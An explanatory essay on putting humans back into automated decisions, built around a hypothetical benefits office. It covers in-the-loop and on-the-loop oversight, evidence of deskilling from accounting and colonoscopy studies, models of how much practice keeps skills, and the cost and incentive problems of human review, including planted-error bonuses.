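# Putting humans back into automated decisions: the cost, the politics and the disputes over human oversight

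## What it means to put a person back into an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or an action, using either simple rules or a trained model. Governments use automated decisions to grant and cut benefits, and companies use them to sort job applicants or freeze bank accounts. Reinstatement means returning the power to make or change such decisions from software to people.

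Putting a person back into an automated decision runs against the technology's original aim. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) notes that the designers of early expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s, programs that captured specialists' knowledge in formal rules, saw human intervention as inefficient or inconsistent. Opinion changed after a series of failures, including racially biased results from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in American criminal justice. European Union lawmakers have since required effective human oversight of high-risk systems through the AI Act. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, notes that these systems include AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits.

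A legal duty to involve a person doesn't specify what that person does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety but obscures the actual work. They would rather ask who takes part, where that person sits, what they can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect. These questions are easier to answer for a single case than in general.

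### One claim among 100,000

An imaginary office uses software to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year, or about 400 every working day. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. A separate company, the developer, built the software. One claim comes from a woman whose employer has cut her hours. Her last payslip includes a one-off payment for untaken holiday. The software treats this payment as regular income and is going to refuse her claim, even though she qualifies by law.

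Her trouble starts before she applies, when officials and programmers turn the statute into business rules, the instructions that the software executes. A rule written at that stage to say that one-off payments do not count would fix the problem for every claimant in her position. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints body, advises agencies to link each rule to the section of the Act behind it and to have policy staff test the software on cases with known answers. Neglecting this stage has harmed people. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*, the Ombudsman reported in August 2025 on software that had cancelled job seekers' income support without considering their circumstances. The institute's headline attributed this to a system that had not been updated when the law changed.

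At the next stage, data entry, the claimant or a clerk types her income into a form with one box for the month's pay, which makes the mistake easy to make. The Ombudsman's guide warns about such narrow fields because a decision can go ahead without anyone realising that information is missing. A clerk who asked about the payslip could enter the right figure. The software then scores the claim. It checks her entry against employer records, which agree with it, and computes an assessed income slightly over the limit. An officer who saw how close the figure was to the limit could hold the claim and telephone her.

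When software refuses a claim that nobody has read, the law may still attach a person's name to the refusal. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the federal government's bills. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) requires a provision that lets software decide to nominate someone, usually a minister or a senior official, as ultimately responsible. The provision usually treats the software's decision as that person's own, so a name on the refusal letter doesn't show that anyone read the claim.

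The letter is the next place where a person could act. Under the Ombudsman's guide, it should give reasons in plain English, along with the findings of fact and the ways to challenge the decision, and staff may edit the text so that the recipient can follow it. An officer editing the letter might wonder about the income figure. More likely, the letter goes out unedited and the claimant has to spot the error herself.

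If she does, she can appeal, which means asking for a review that would not otherwise happen. British data protection law gives people this right when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says the reviewer needs the original data, any new evidence from the claimant, suitable training, and authority to change the outcome. The office handling her claim would normally have a month to respond. The appeal is the first point at which someone with the power to act on the payslip is sure to see it, and by then she has already gone without the money.

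Months later, auditors review the year's decisions using an audit sample, a set of decisions that people check to learn how often the system is wrong. Suppose they recheck 1,000 randomly chosen claims and find 50 errors. Their best estimate is that 5% of all decisions, about 5,000, were wrong, with a 95% margin of roughly 3,600 to 6,400. The office can now estimate how many people were affected, but it can identify only the 50 whose errors the auditors found. The woman with the holiday pay had a one in a hundred chance of having her file checked.

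Human review is a general term for a person examining an automated decision, before or after it takes effect. Appeals and audits are both forms of it, but they serve different purposes. Under the ICO's guidance, spot checks cannot replace review on request, because the affected person does not initiate them.

### A gate and a switch

The two most common labels for the human role describe a person's part at the moment of decision. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, so a refusal letter waits until an officer approves it. With a human on the loop, the software decides by default while a person watches and can step in, so the letter goes out unless an officer stops it. An override is a power rather than a role, and it lets the officer replace the software's result with their own, for example by granting a claim that the software would refuse.

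Writers in law, computer science and psychology use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely, often interchangeably. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing the terms by the person's causal role. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning the process produces its decision without that contribution, but the person could have prevented, modified or overridden it. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

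The test of a person's role in an automated decision is what happens when they are absent. If the officer at the benefits office is ill for a week and refusals need approval, every refusal from that week's 2,000 or so claims waits for the officer. If the officer merely has two days to veto each refusal, the letters go out on schedule. The officer's screen may look the same in both cases, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them. An older and influential scale of automation, by the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, treats the timed veto as only slightly more automatic, placing approval at level 5 and the veto at level 6.

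On this account, a compulsory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, because the decision still waits for it. An officer on the loop who rightly leaves a decision alone has not affected it, but the watching still has value because the officer would have resisted a bad decision. One person can also hold both roles, approving refusals while monitoring the software that recommends them. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem because someone who has to keep the process moving is badly placed to criticise it. They suggest a second, independent overseer at a higher level.

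A person can pass the causal test by being necessary to a decision without having any influence over it. The clerk who types in the income figure passes, since no decision would be made without an entry, but has no say over the result. British guidance closes this gap. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) excludes people who only design the system or enter the data, and counts involvement as meaningful only where someone assesses the decision before the organisation applies it and has the discretion and authority to change it. Any proposal to bring a person back therefore has to establish whether the decision waits for them and whether they can change it.

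The corrective role also varies with timing. Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring, where the officer can still stop this woman's refusal, from periodic review, where a weekly look at the logs can improve only later decisions. A Friday check counts as live monitoring if it comes before the week's letters go out, because the officer can still change those decisions. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form, in which people set limits on the software beforehand and revise them in light of its results. They count this as real control so long as people go back and adjust the limits, whereas the ICO gives no credit for design work because it comes too early to influence any particular case. The ICO's view is right for a single claim, while Baum and Laux's is right for the process that handles all claims.

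### Four changes under one name

A demand to "put humans back" can mean any of four changes to the office, and they would treat the holiday-pay claim quite differently.

The most complete way to put a person back is to end the automation, so that officers decide claims again and software at most advises them. The Ombudsman's guide already expects agencies to keep a small reserve of trained officers who can decide by hand and explain the result if the system fails. The change can also be partial. *AllotNet*'s working rule for aid is that software may queue cases for people but "may not reject anyone on its own". If the benefits office applied this rule, it could not refuse a claim without an officer's involvement, and the woman would have a fair chance of keeping her claim open.

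Restoring an override lets officers replace a result they think is wrong, while the software still decides ordinary claims. It helps a claimant only if an officer looks at the claim and is willing to disagree with the software. The override also needs legal groundwork, and OPC's note tells agencies to work out whether a substituted decision can itself be reviewed on its merits and how it fits with the rest of the appeals system. The formal power may have little effect in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits. According to Avola's entry in a public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation observed that the register could not show the conditions caseworkers work under. They might be short of time, and might have to justify each departure from the tool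 to quality-assurance staff. This is only a suspicion about Avola, though people who have worked under a quality checker will find it plausible.

Review on request adds a person after the decision without changing how the decision is made. It costs less because people look only at disputed claims, but it misses everyone who doesn't understand the decision letter or is too exhausted to contest it. The choice between review on request and an override is politically contested. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, the Australian government responded to complaints about its aged care algorithm in October 2026 by strengthening the review route, while the Ombudsman wanted assessors to be able to override the algorithm.

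The last change is to have a team supervise the whole system. The team watches refusal rates, complaints and audit samples, and it can rewrite a rule or halt the software. It probably wouldn't act in time to help this claimant, but if it found the holiday-pay error and removed it from the rules, it might spare the next thousand.

Supervision of this kind has become more important with AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as running commands or sending messages. The stages of an agent's work may not be known in advance, as those of a benefit claim are. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the places where a person might still act, from setting the goal and approving the plan to confirming a transaction or investigating an incident afterwards, and notes that the information available and the workload differ at each. *The 2026 Singapore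 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it unworkable for people to approve every action on long tasks, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and how reversible the action is. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that both loop models assume identifiable moments for intervention, and that reacting to an agent's actions, whether live or afterwards, reaches a structural limit.

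### Why going back is hard, and why its supporters disagree

Reinstatement faces two problems, and the first is practical. An office that automated its claims years ago has usually stopped training people to decide them, and staff who once could do so lose the ability through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Baum and Laux draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described in 1983 how automation leaves people with the harder part of a job while taking away the routine work that kept them good at it. The office also still receives 400 claims a day, and someone has to pay for the hours people spend deciding them.

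Putting an officer back into a decision does not guarantee that they will exercise judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, as when an officer sees "over the limit" and stops looking at the payslip. Rubber-stamping is approving the output without examining it at all. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a manager is formally the decision-maker for two candidates, but weighs up the successful candidate's whole profile and rejects the other with a click because of a low automated score.

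The second problem is that people who agree on bringing humans back disagree about what those humans should do. *AllotNet* leaves the final decision on each refusal to a person. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared overseer who can switch the system off may protect people better than a bored one who has to approve each decision. They also differ over where in the process the person should sit, and whether that person should be a caseworker, an independent reviewer or someone else. These choices involve a trade-off, because an officer who examines every claim has little time for each, while a supervisor with time to study the whole system won't see individual cases like that of the woman with the holiday pay.

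## Why skills and staff are hard to restore after automation

Returning decisions to people assumes that the organisation still has people who can make them. Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" described how operators lose practice at the work they must take over when an automatic system cannot cope. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, trace today's concern about people who check AI's work back to her. Better automation makes the problem worse, because the less often a system fails, the less practice its operators get at taking over.

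Ten years after its software took over, the benefits office could find it hard to return to deciding claims by hand. The remaining officers once knew how to treat a one-off holiday payment, but they haven't had to do it since. Several of their colleagues have retired, and the office hired no trainees to replace them because the software now takes the simple claims that trainees used to learn on. The handbook for deciding a claim by hand describes forms that no longer exist. The old case files are of limited help because they show the income that the software assessed and often lack the payslip behind it. The office would have to rebuild all of this while new claims kept arriving.

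### A firm that switched its software off

Skill loss is hard to see while the software works, because nobody has to do the job without it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied accountants who lost a program they relied on at a Finnish IT services company of almost 1,000 staff, which also did accounting for clients. The company had used the specialised program for more than a decade to manage fixed assets, the long-lived property that a company writes off over several years. In 2015 management replaced it and the general accounting system with a single package, which left the accountants to do most fixed-asset work by hand, typically in a spreadsheet.

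The work is notoriously complicated in Finland. A company can record depreciation, the yearly loss in an asset's value, in its accounts without yet claiming it for tax, so the two sets of figures can differ. If nobody adjusts for the difference, it builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace. The old program had calculated both figures, filled in the tax forms and prepared answers to likely questions from the tax office. The accountants only had to enter each asset's details.

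The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and April 2017. They first interviewed 13 of the firm's accountants, then two people at the company that sold the program. Finally, they interviewed the two accountants who had used both the old and the new system a second time, and spoke to those accountants' manager.

The accountants had trusted the program, with some reason, since neither the auditors nor the tax office had complained about its reports. They rarely opened its built-in guide to the logic behind the calculations. When tax law changed, they attended training sessions that seemed more relevant to the software than to them. As a result, they didn't know everything the old system did and couldn't fully specify what the new one needed to do. The people choosing the new package left out the function that allocated depreciation differences to the fixed assets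 because they thought it was a "luxury feature". Eventually the balance sheet stopped matching, and the accountants discovered that nobody had made these allocations for two years.

Two accountants had used both systems. One had done the work by hand before the program was introduced but had since forgotten how. The other had only ever done it with the program, so she had never learned to do it by hand.

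The staff regained their skills in several ways. They read the regulations, copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and worked backwards to its rules. They could still open the old interface, so they checked their new calculations against past client data. They solved difficult cases as a group and wrote manuals for the next person. The firm sent them on chamber of commerce courses and, for the hardest cases, bought advice from the old program's supplier. An organisation that had deleted the old system, or whose supplier had gone out of business, would have found this much harder.

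The recovery also changed people's jobs. One accountant who had mainly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she considered a change for the worse. Her manager was glad that staff understood the work again, because they could tell when a number looked wrong. But he still thought the thin margins in outsourced accounting made automation the better choice.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, built a general model from an accounting firm's experience of losing skills to automation. Reliance on software makes people complacent, so they assume that all is well without knowing whether it is. They lose track of what the software is doing, stop maintaining their own competence and stop assessing the output. Their skill erodes, which makes them more reliant on the software. Complacency also spreads through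 the organisation, and neither workers nor managers may notice the loss. In this model, losing a skill isn't a problem if the skill is obsolete. It is dangerous when people remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand, such as tax reports for which an accountant is legally responsible.

The 2018 evidence comes from one firm, and the account of the switch relies mainly on three people. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after the program's use, so the researchers inferred the loss from what people remembered. The new package also lacked functions that the old one had, which would have caused trouble even for well-practised accountants. Studies of other business software have reached different conclusions about whether it deskills its users. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one that found no such effect, and another in which workers made up for knowing less about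 the task by knowing more about the system. The Finnish case shows how a loss of skill can stay hidden for years, but one firm is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

### Measuring the loss in colonoscopy

Medicine offers a more direct measurement. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate at four Polish centres over roughly three months before and three months after the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The date of an examination then determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

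The researchers compared only the unassisted examinations, 795 before and 648 after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rates fell at all four centres, and the overall decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

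The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, without a control group, so something other than the AI may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and busier doctors may have been less careful. The decline was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, which chance alone tends to produce.

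With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unassisted before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the doctors' unassisted performance. But the rates with and without AI would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) reports that correspondents have disputed the causal interpretation and that the Budzyń paper now carries a correction restoring an omitted variable.

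Other critics accept the decline but question whether it is harmful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention to tasks such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which fits this view, although these growths were too rare for a precise comparison. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating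 and called for rigorous trials.

The study closest to a replication found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

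The Norwegian data don't rule out a small loss. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds beforehand, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range allows for a modest decline but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different growths. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

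Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would be encouraging for an office that plans to end its automation, but the Norwegian doctors had each used the AI for only 69 to 312 examinations, and they had carried out every examination themselves. Officers whose software has decided claims for ten years have not had that practice.

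There is little other clinical evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. They caution that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

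Relying on AI may harm learners' skills more than experts'. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library. They gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code unaided. In a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but once they lost access, they scored below classmates who had never used it. The number of learners may also be shrinking. Bauer cites an estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. If AI takes over the simple tasks on which juniors used to learn, an organisation can run short of future experts even if its current ones keep their skills.

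### How much practice keeps a skill constant

Singh and colleagues express Bainbridge's problem as a formula. In their model, a worker who is less skilled than the AI handles a share h of the work, and the AI does the rest. The AI fails with probability π. The worker learns at rate φ and loses skill at rate γ.

In each period, the worker gains and loses the following amounts of skill, where "gap" is the difference between the AI's skill and the worker's:

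Gain = φ × h × π × (1 − π) × gap

Loss = γ × (1 − h) × (1 − π) × gap

The gain depends on both π and 1 − π because the model assumes that people learn best from a system that usually works but sometimes fails. They need good output to learn from and failures to practise on. The loss comes from the work left to the AI when it functions. Skill stays constant when the gain equals the loss. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves φhπ = γ(1 − h), which gives:

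h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same rate (φ = γ), a worker must handle 67% of the work to keep their skill constant when the AI fails half the time. That share rises to 91% at a 10% failure rate and 99% at 1%. At the benefits office, officers would have to handle about 364 of the 400 daily claims at a 10% failure rate, and 396 at 1%, for every officer's skill to stay constant. Faster learning helps less as the AI improves. If people learned five times as fast as they forgot, the required share would fall to 67% at a 10% failure rate but only to 95% at 1%.

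These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that only failures provide useful practice. Bauer relaxes it by supposing that checking a correct output teaches a fraction κ as much as dealing with a failure. The formula becomes:

h = γ / (φ[κ + π(1 − κ)] + γ)

With φ = γ, the required shares are:

| AI failure rate | Only failures teach (κ = 0) | Correct outputs teach half as much (κ = 0.5) | Correct outputs teach equally (κ = 1) |
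|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 65% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% | 50% |

The required share still rises with reliability unless correct outputs teach exactly as much as failures, but it rises much less at κ = 0.5. Bauer's estimate for radiology falls from 92% to 67% when κ goes from 0 to 0.5. He suspects κ is near zero, citing an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But κ remains essentially unknown, because the experiment shows how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead people, not how much they learn from checking a correct one.

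The other inputs are uncertain too. Bauer chose learning and erosion rates of a plausible order of magnitude, and he set radiology's erosion rate high on the basis of the disputed Polish study. The model reduces skill to a single number and assumes that workers who already match the AI never lose any. It also leaves out training away from the job. Gan and Gan point out that simulations or designed exercises might replace some routine cases if they preserve the skill.

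Bauer concludes that a radiology department would need its radiologists to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive machine input. But the formula applies to each worker separately, so an organisation that needs only a reserve could keep a small team in near-constant practice and let the AI handle most of the total workload. The benefits office might have ten officers decide 20 claims each by hand every day, leaving the other 200 to the software. Whether ten officers would be enough depends on how many claims they would have to take over if the software stopped.

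### When an organisation pays for a reserve

Keeping even a small reserve of staff costs money in lost output as well as wages. In the model by Singh and colleagues, involving a worker who is less skilled than the AI lowers output today, so a firm does it only because the worker may have to take over later. The firm therefore chooses a target level of skill and gives the most practice to its least-skilled workers, stopping once they reach the target. It favours them because they gain the most from practice and their extra skill adds less to the wage bill.

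A firm that expects its AI to fail less often has less reason to pay for this practice, even though, under the formula, its workers need more practice as failures become rarer. An AI that produces better work but fails just as often doesn't reduce that incentive, because the firm still needs people equally often.

The pattern can change when workers are free to leave. In the model, the market sets wages, so firms compete partly through the skills that a job builds. More skilled workers value those skills most, so a firm may try to attract them by shifting practice towards them. But if workers respond only weakly to the chance to learn, firms invest less in skill when workers can leave, because they may lose the people they train. These results are theoretical, and the model includes only revenue and wages. At a benefits office, the claimant bears much of the harm from a wrong refusal, so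 the office has even less financial reason to maintain a reserve.

Gan and Gan show that an organisation may have good reason to let its reserve of human skill shrink, even if it bears the full cost of its errors. In their model, people work alongside an automated checker, and the better the checker is, the less valuable extra human skill is while the checker works. In their simulations, the organisation with the weakest checker caught 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first failed. The one with the strongest checker caught 99.3% in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first failed, because that organisation had stopped giving its staff routine practice. After ten periods of rebuilding, the gap between the two had narrowed to 6 percentage points. These figures come from chosen parameters rather than real organisations.

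An organisation can't rely on retraining staff after a failure, because the training takes time. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. If the organisation needs a skill level of 1 throughout the wait, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37. If it started at 1, it would have 0.73 by the last decision before the training took effect. It can start with less if other trained people are already on their way, or if handling cases during the failure restores some of the skill.

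Some regulators require workers to keep in practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Some evidence supports the emphasis on recent practice. In a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, cited by Gan and Gan, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. A benefits office could set a similar minimum for claims decided by hand, though meeting it wouldn't prove that officers could still spot the holiday-pay error.

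### What remains after the software is gone

Retrained officers would still inherit the software's records and routines. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title term for the social, institutional and technical remnants that continue to affect an organisation after it withdraws an AI system. One type, capability debris, is the loss of human judgement. The others are contaminated data, leftover procedures, damaged trust, unresolved responsibility and continuing harm to disadvantaged people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, this harm continued after the system ended, with many victims still waiting for compensation.

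Data debris forms when an organisation stores a system's outputs as if they were facts. If the benefits software recorded a holiday payment as regular income, an officer who reopened the file might repeat the mistake, and a replacement system trained on those files could learn the error as a rule. Procedural debris is harder to spot because it can look like ordinary office practice. Long after the software has gone, staff may still use its thresholds and categories or send the same kinds of claim for extra checks.

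Evidence for these effects is uneven. Frimpong discusses an experimental Amazon recruitment tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool, but no public account shows whether it changed how the company's recruiters judged applicants afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence on them is an inference. The Finnish firm provides firmer evidence of lost capability, although the accountants were able to use its old records to reconstruct the calculations.

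Frimpong proposes that organisations withdrawing a system preserve a record of its decisions, review what went wrong, repair the harm and assign responsibility for the remaining problems. For the benefits office, that would mean keeping the old rules and the original evidence, and marking which entries came from the software. Officers could then consult past cases without assuming that every result was correct.

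## The price of human review at scale

Suppose the benefits office has rebuilt a team that can decide claims by hand and wants an officer to check every result before it takes effect. An officer might need 12 minutes to open a claim, compare the payslip with the assessed income, and approve or change the decision. Checking all 100,000 decisions then takes 20,000 hours a year. At 1,500 working hours per person, that is about 13 full-time staff, each handling about 30 claims a day. Checking 5% of the decisions takes 1,000 hours, less than one full-time job. If the software refuses 20,000 claims and officers check only those, the work takes 4,000 hours, or about 2.7 full-time staff.

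The time per claim matters as much as the number of claims. An officer who telephones the employer about an unusual payment might spend half an hour on it, and full review at that pace needs 33 staff. At two minutes a claim, it needs just over two staff. An office that has promised a human check on every decision can therefore keep its promise and cut the cost by five-sixths by allowing two minutes per claim instead of 12. An officer would then have approved the refusal of the woman with the holiday pay, probably without anyone having read her payslip.

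Compulsory review also makes all claimants wait, including those whose original results were correct. If the work needs 13.3 officers and the office hires 13, about 2,500 claims are still waiting at the end of the first year, and a new claim has to wait more than six working days. If the office takes six months to replace an officer who leaves, the wait grows by another nine days.

Training and management add to the wage bill. If officers spend 5% of their time on training and every ten of them need a manager, the 13 posts become about 15. Officers will also wrongly change some of the software's correct decisions. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, as the audit estimated. If officers wrongly change 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions, they create 950 new errors.

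### Why attention gets dearer as software improves

Better software makes fewer mistakes, but officers still have to read every claim to find them. If officers catch 60% of the errors, each correction takes about 7 hours of review when the software is wrong 5% of the time, and 33 hours when it is wrong 1% of the time. Staying alert also becomes less rewarding, because an officer with 30 claims a day sees about three wrong results a day at a 10% error rate, but only three a fortnight at 1%.

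Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the resulting problem for employers in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extended their result to a much wider range of payment schemes. In the extended model, the AI gets a task wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e, between 0 and 1, which the employer can't observe and which costs the reviewer c(e). When the AI is wrong, the reviewer notices and corrects the error with probability q(e). The final result is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it:

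Accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

A reviewer who approves everything unread still achieves an accuracy of 1 − p, which is 99% when p is 1%. Now let the employer pay an amount R for each correct result. The reviewer earns R × (1 − p) per task without looking, and effort adds only R × p × q(e). A self-interested reviewer works harder until a little more effort costs as much as it earns:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

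Here q′(e) and c′(e) are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. Rearranging gives R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)). Once the employer sets a level of effort, R must grow in proportion to 1/p. The employer also pays R on nearly every task, because nearly every result is correct.

Yin and colleagues prove that this holds for any scheme in which pay is linear in the number of correct results, provided that reviewers care only about their average pay and not about its variability:

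Expected pay ≥ C / p

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the lower bound rises from 10C to 100C, where C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort the employer wants. Paying only for results that pass a random spot check doesn't avoid the problem, because most of the checked results would have been right without the reviewer.

An employer might try something more elaborate, such as a large bonus for a perfect month or a payment for agreeing with other reviewers. For any rule that depends only on accuracy and rewards it, the bound is weaker:

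Expected pay ≥ μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

The function μ gives the reviewer's satisfaction from a sum of money, and μ⁻¹ converts satisfaction back into money. For a reviewer who values every extra euro equally, cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% doubles this lower bound. The bound still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero, and a workable scheme could cost more.

The proofs assume that reviewers work only for money, but many benefits officers also care whether a claimant gets what the law allows, and few offices pay them for each claim they decide correctly. The model also rules out negative pay. An employer who could fine reviewers for mistakes could recover some of what it pays them for the AI's correct answers. The 1/p result is therefore a prediction about incentives rather than a measured price.

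There is some evidence that people put in less effort when an AI gives them a confident prediction (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). In a separate model, Qi and Wang (2026, *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*) show that this can be harmless or even useful when workers judge the AI correctly, because they spend the time they save on other tasks and total output rises. Workers who overrate the AI cut their effort so much that a better AI can make the combined result worse.

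Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists three ways managers may respond. They may delay adopting better AI, let the AI work alone and accept its failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. A benefits office would find the last option hard to defend, because it would wrongly refuse more people in order to keep its officers alert.

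### Paying people to catch planted errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors on purpose. With probability ρ, the employer turns a task into a test by showing the reviewer a wrong AI output whose correct answer the employer already knows. A reviewer who corrects it earns a bonus b. Reviewers can't tell in advance which tasks are tests, so they choose their effort before knowing, and the best choice satisfies:

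ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

The AI's error rate p doesn't appear in this equation. The employer sets the number of errors worth looking for, so a more accurate AI no longer weakens the incentive.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the formula with a simple case in which q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2 and the reviewer values every extra unit of money equally. Effort then equals ρ × b. If 5% of tasks are tests, a bonus of 16 units produces an effort of 0.8. Reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, so the bonus costs the employer 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 units per task on average. The same assumptions give the cost of buying that effort through pay per correct result:

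| AI error rate | Expected pay per task, paying for correct results | Expected bonus per task, 5% planted errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7.84 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 79.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 799.84 | 0.64 |

The units are arbitrary, but the effort costs the reviewer only 0.32 per task on the same scale. The bonus column leaves out basic wages and the work of preparing the tests.

Employers can make test cases by altering the AI's output or by reusing past errors that people have corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may not look like the AI's natural mistakes. Past errors are real mistakes, but the employer needs a stock of them. Yin and colleagues argue that, with either method, a reviewer should generally have to check the case, as the employer wants, to discover that it is a test.

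The method suits the main example, in which people label data for statistical research and a planted error harms nobody. In a benefits office, if a live claimant's correct grant were switched to a refusal as a test, she could lose her money if the officer missed the switch. The office would have to hold back every test decision until it had restored the true result. It would also need someone to decide the claim by hand beforehand, so that it knew the true result.

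Copies of closed files would be safer but less convincing, because a conscientious officer who telephones the employer about a strange payment will soon learn that the claim is two years old. Past errors also include only the kinds that somebody has already noticed, so officers won't learn to look for the holiday-pay mistake from reused files if nobody has found it. Adding 5,000 test files a year to the real claims would take another 1,000 hours of review, plus the time to prepare them.

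A bonus for finding errors may also encourage officers to see errors that aren't there. The model leaves this out because it assumes reviewers never change a correct result to a wrong one. In experiments with survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chooses the most informative cases to label, cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% and 70% respectively. But the reviewers' behaviour in these experiments came from the same simple formulas. How real officers would respond to planted claims remains untested.

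### A company whose reviewers could not keep up

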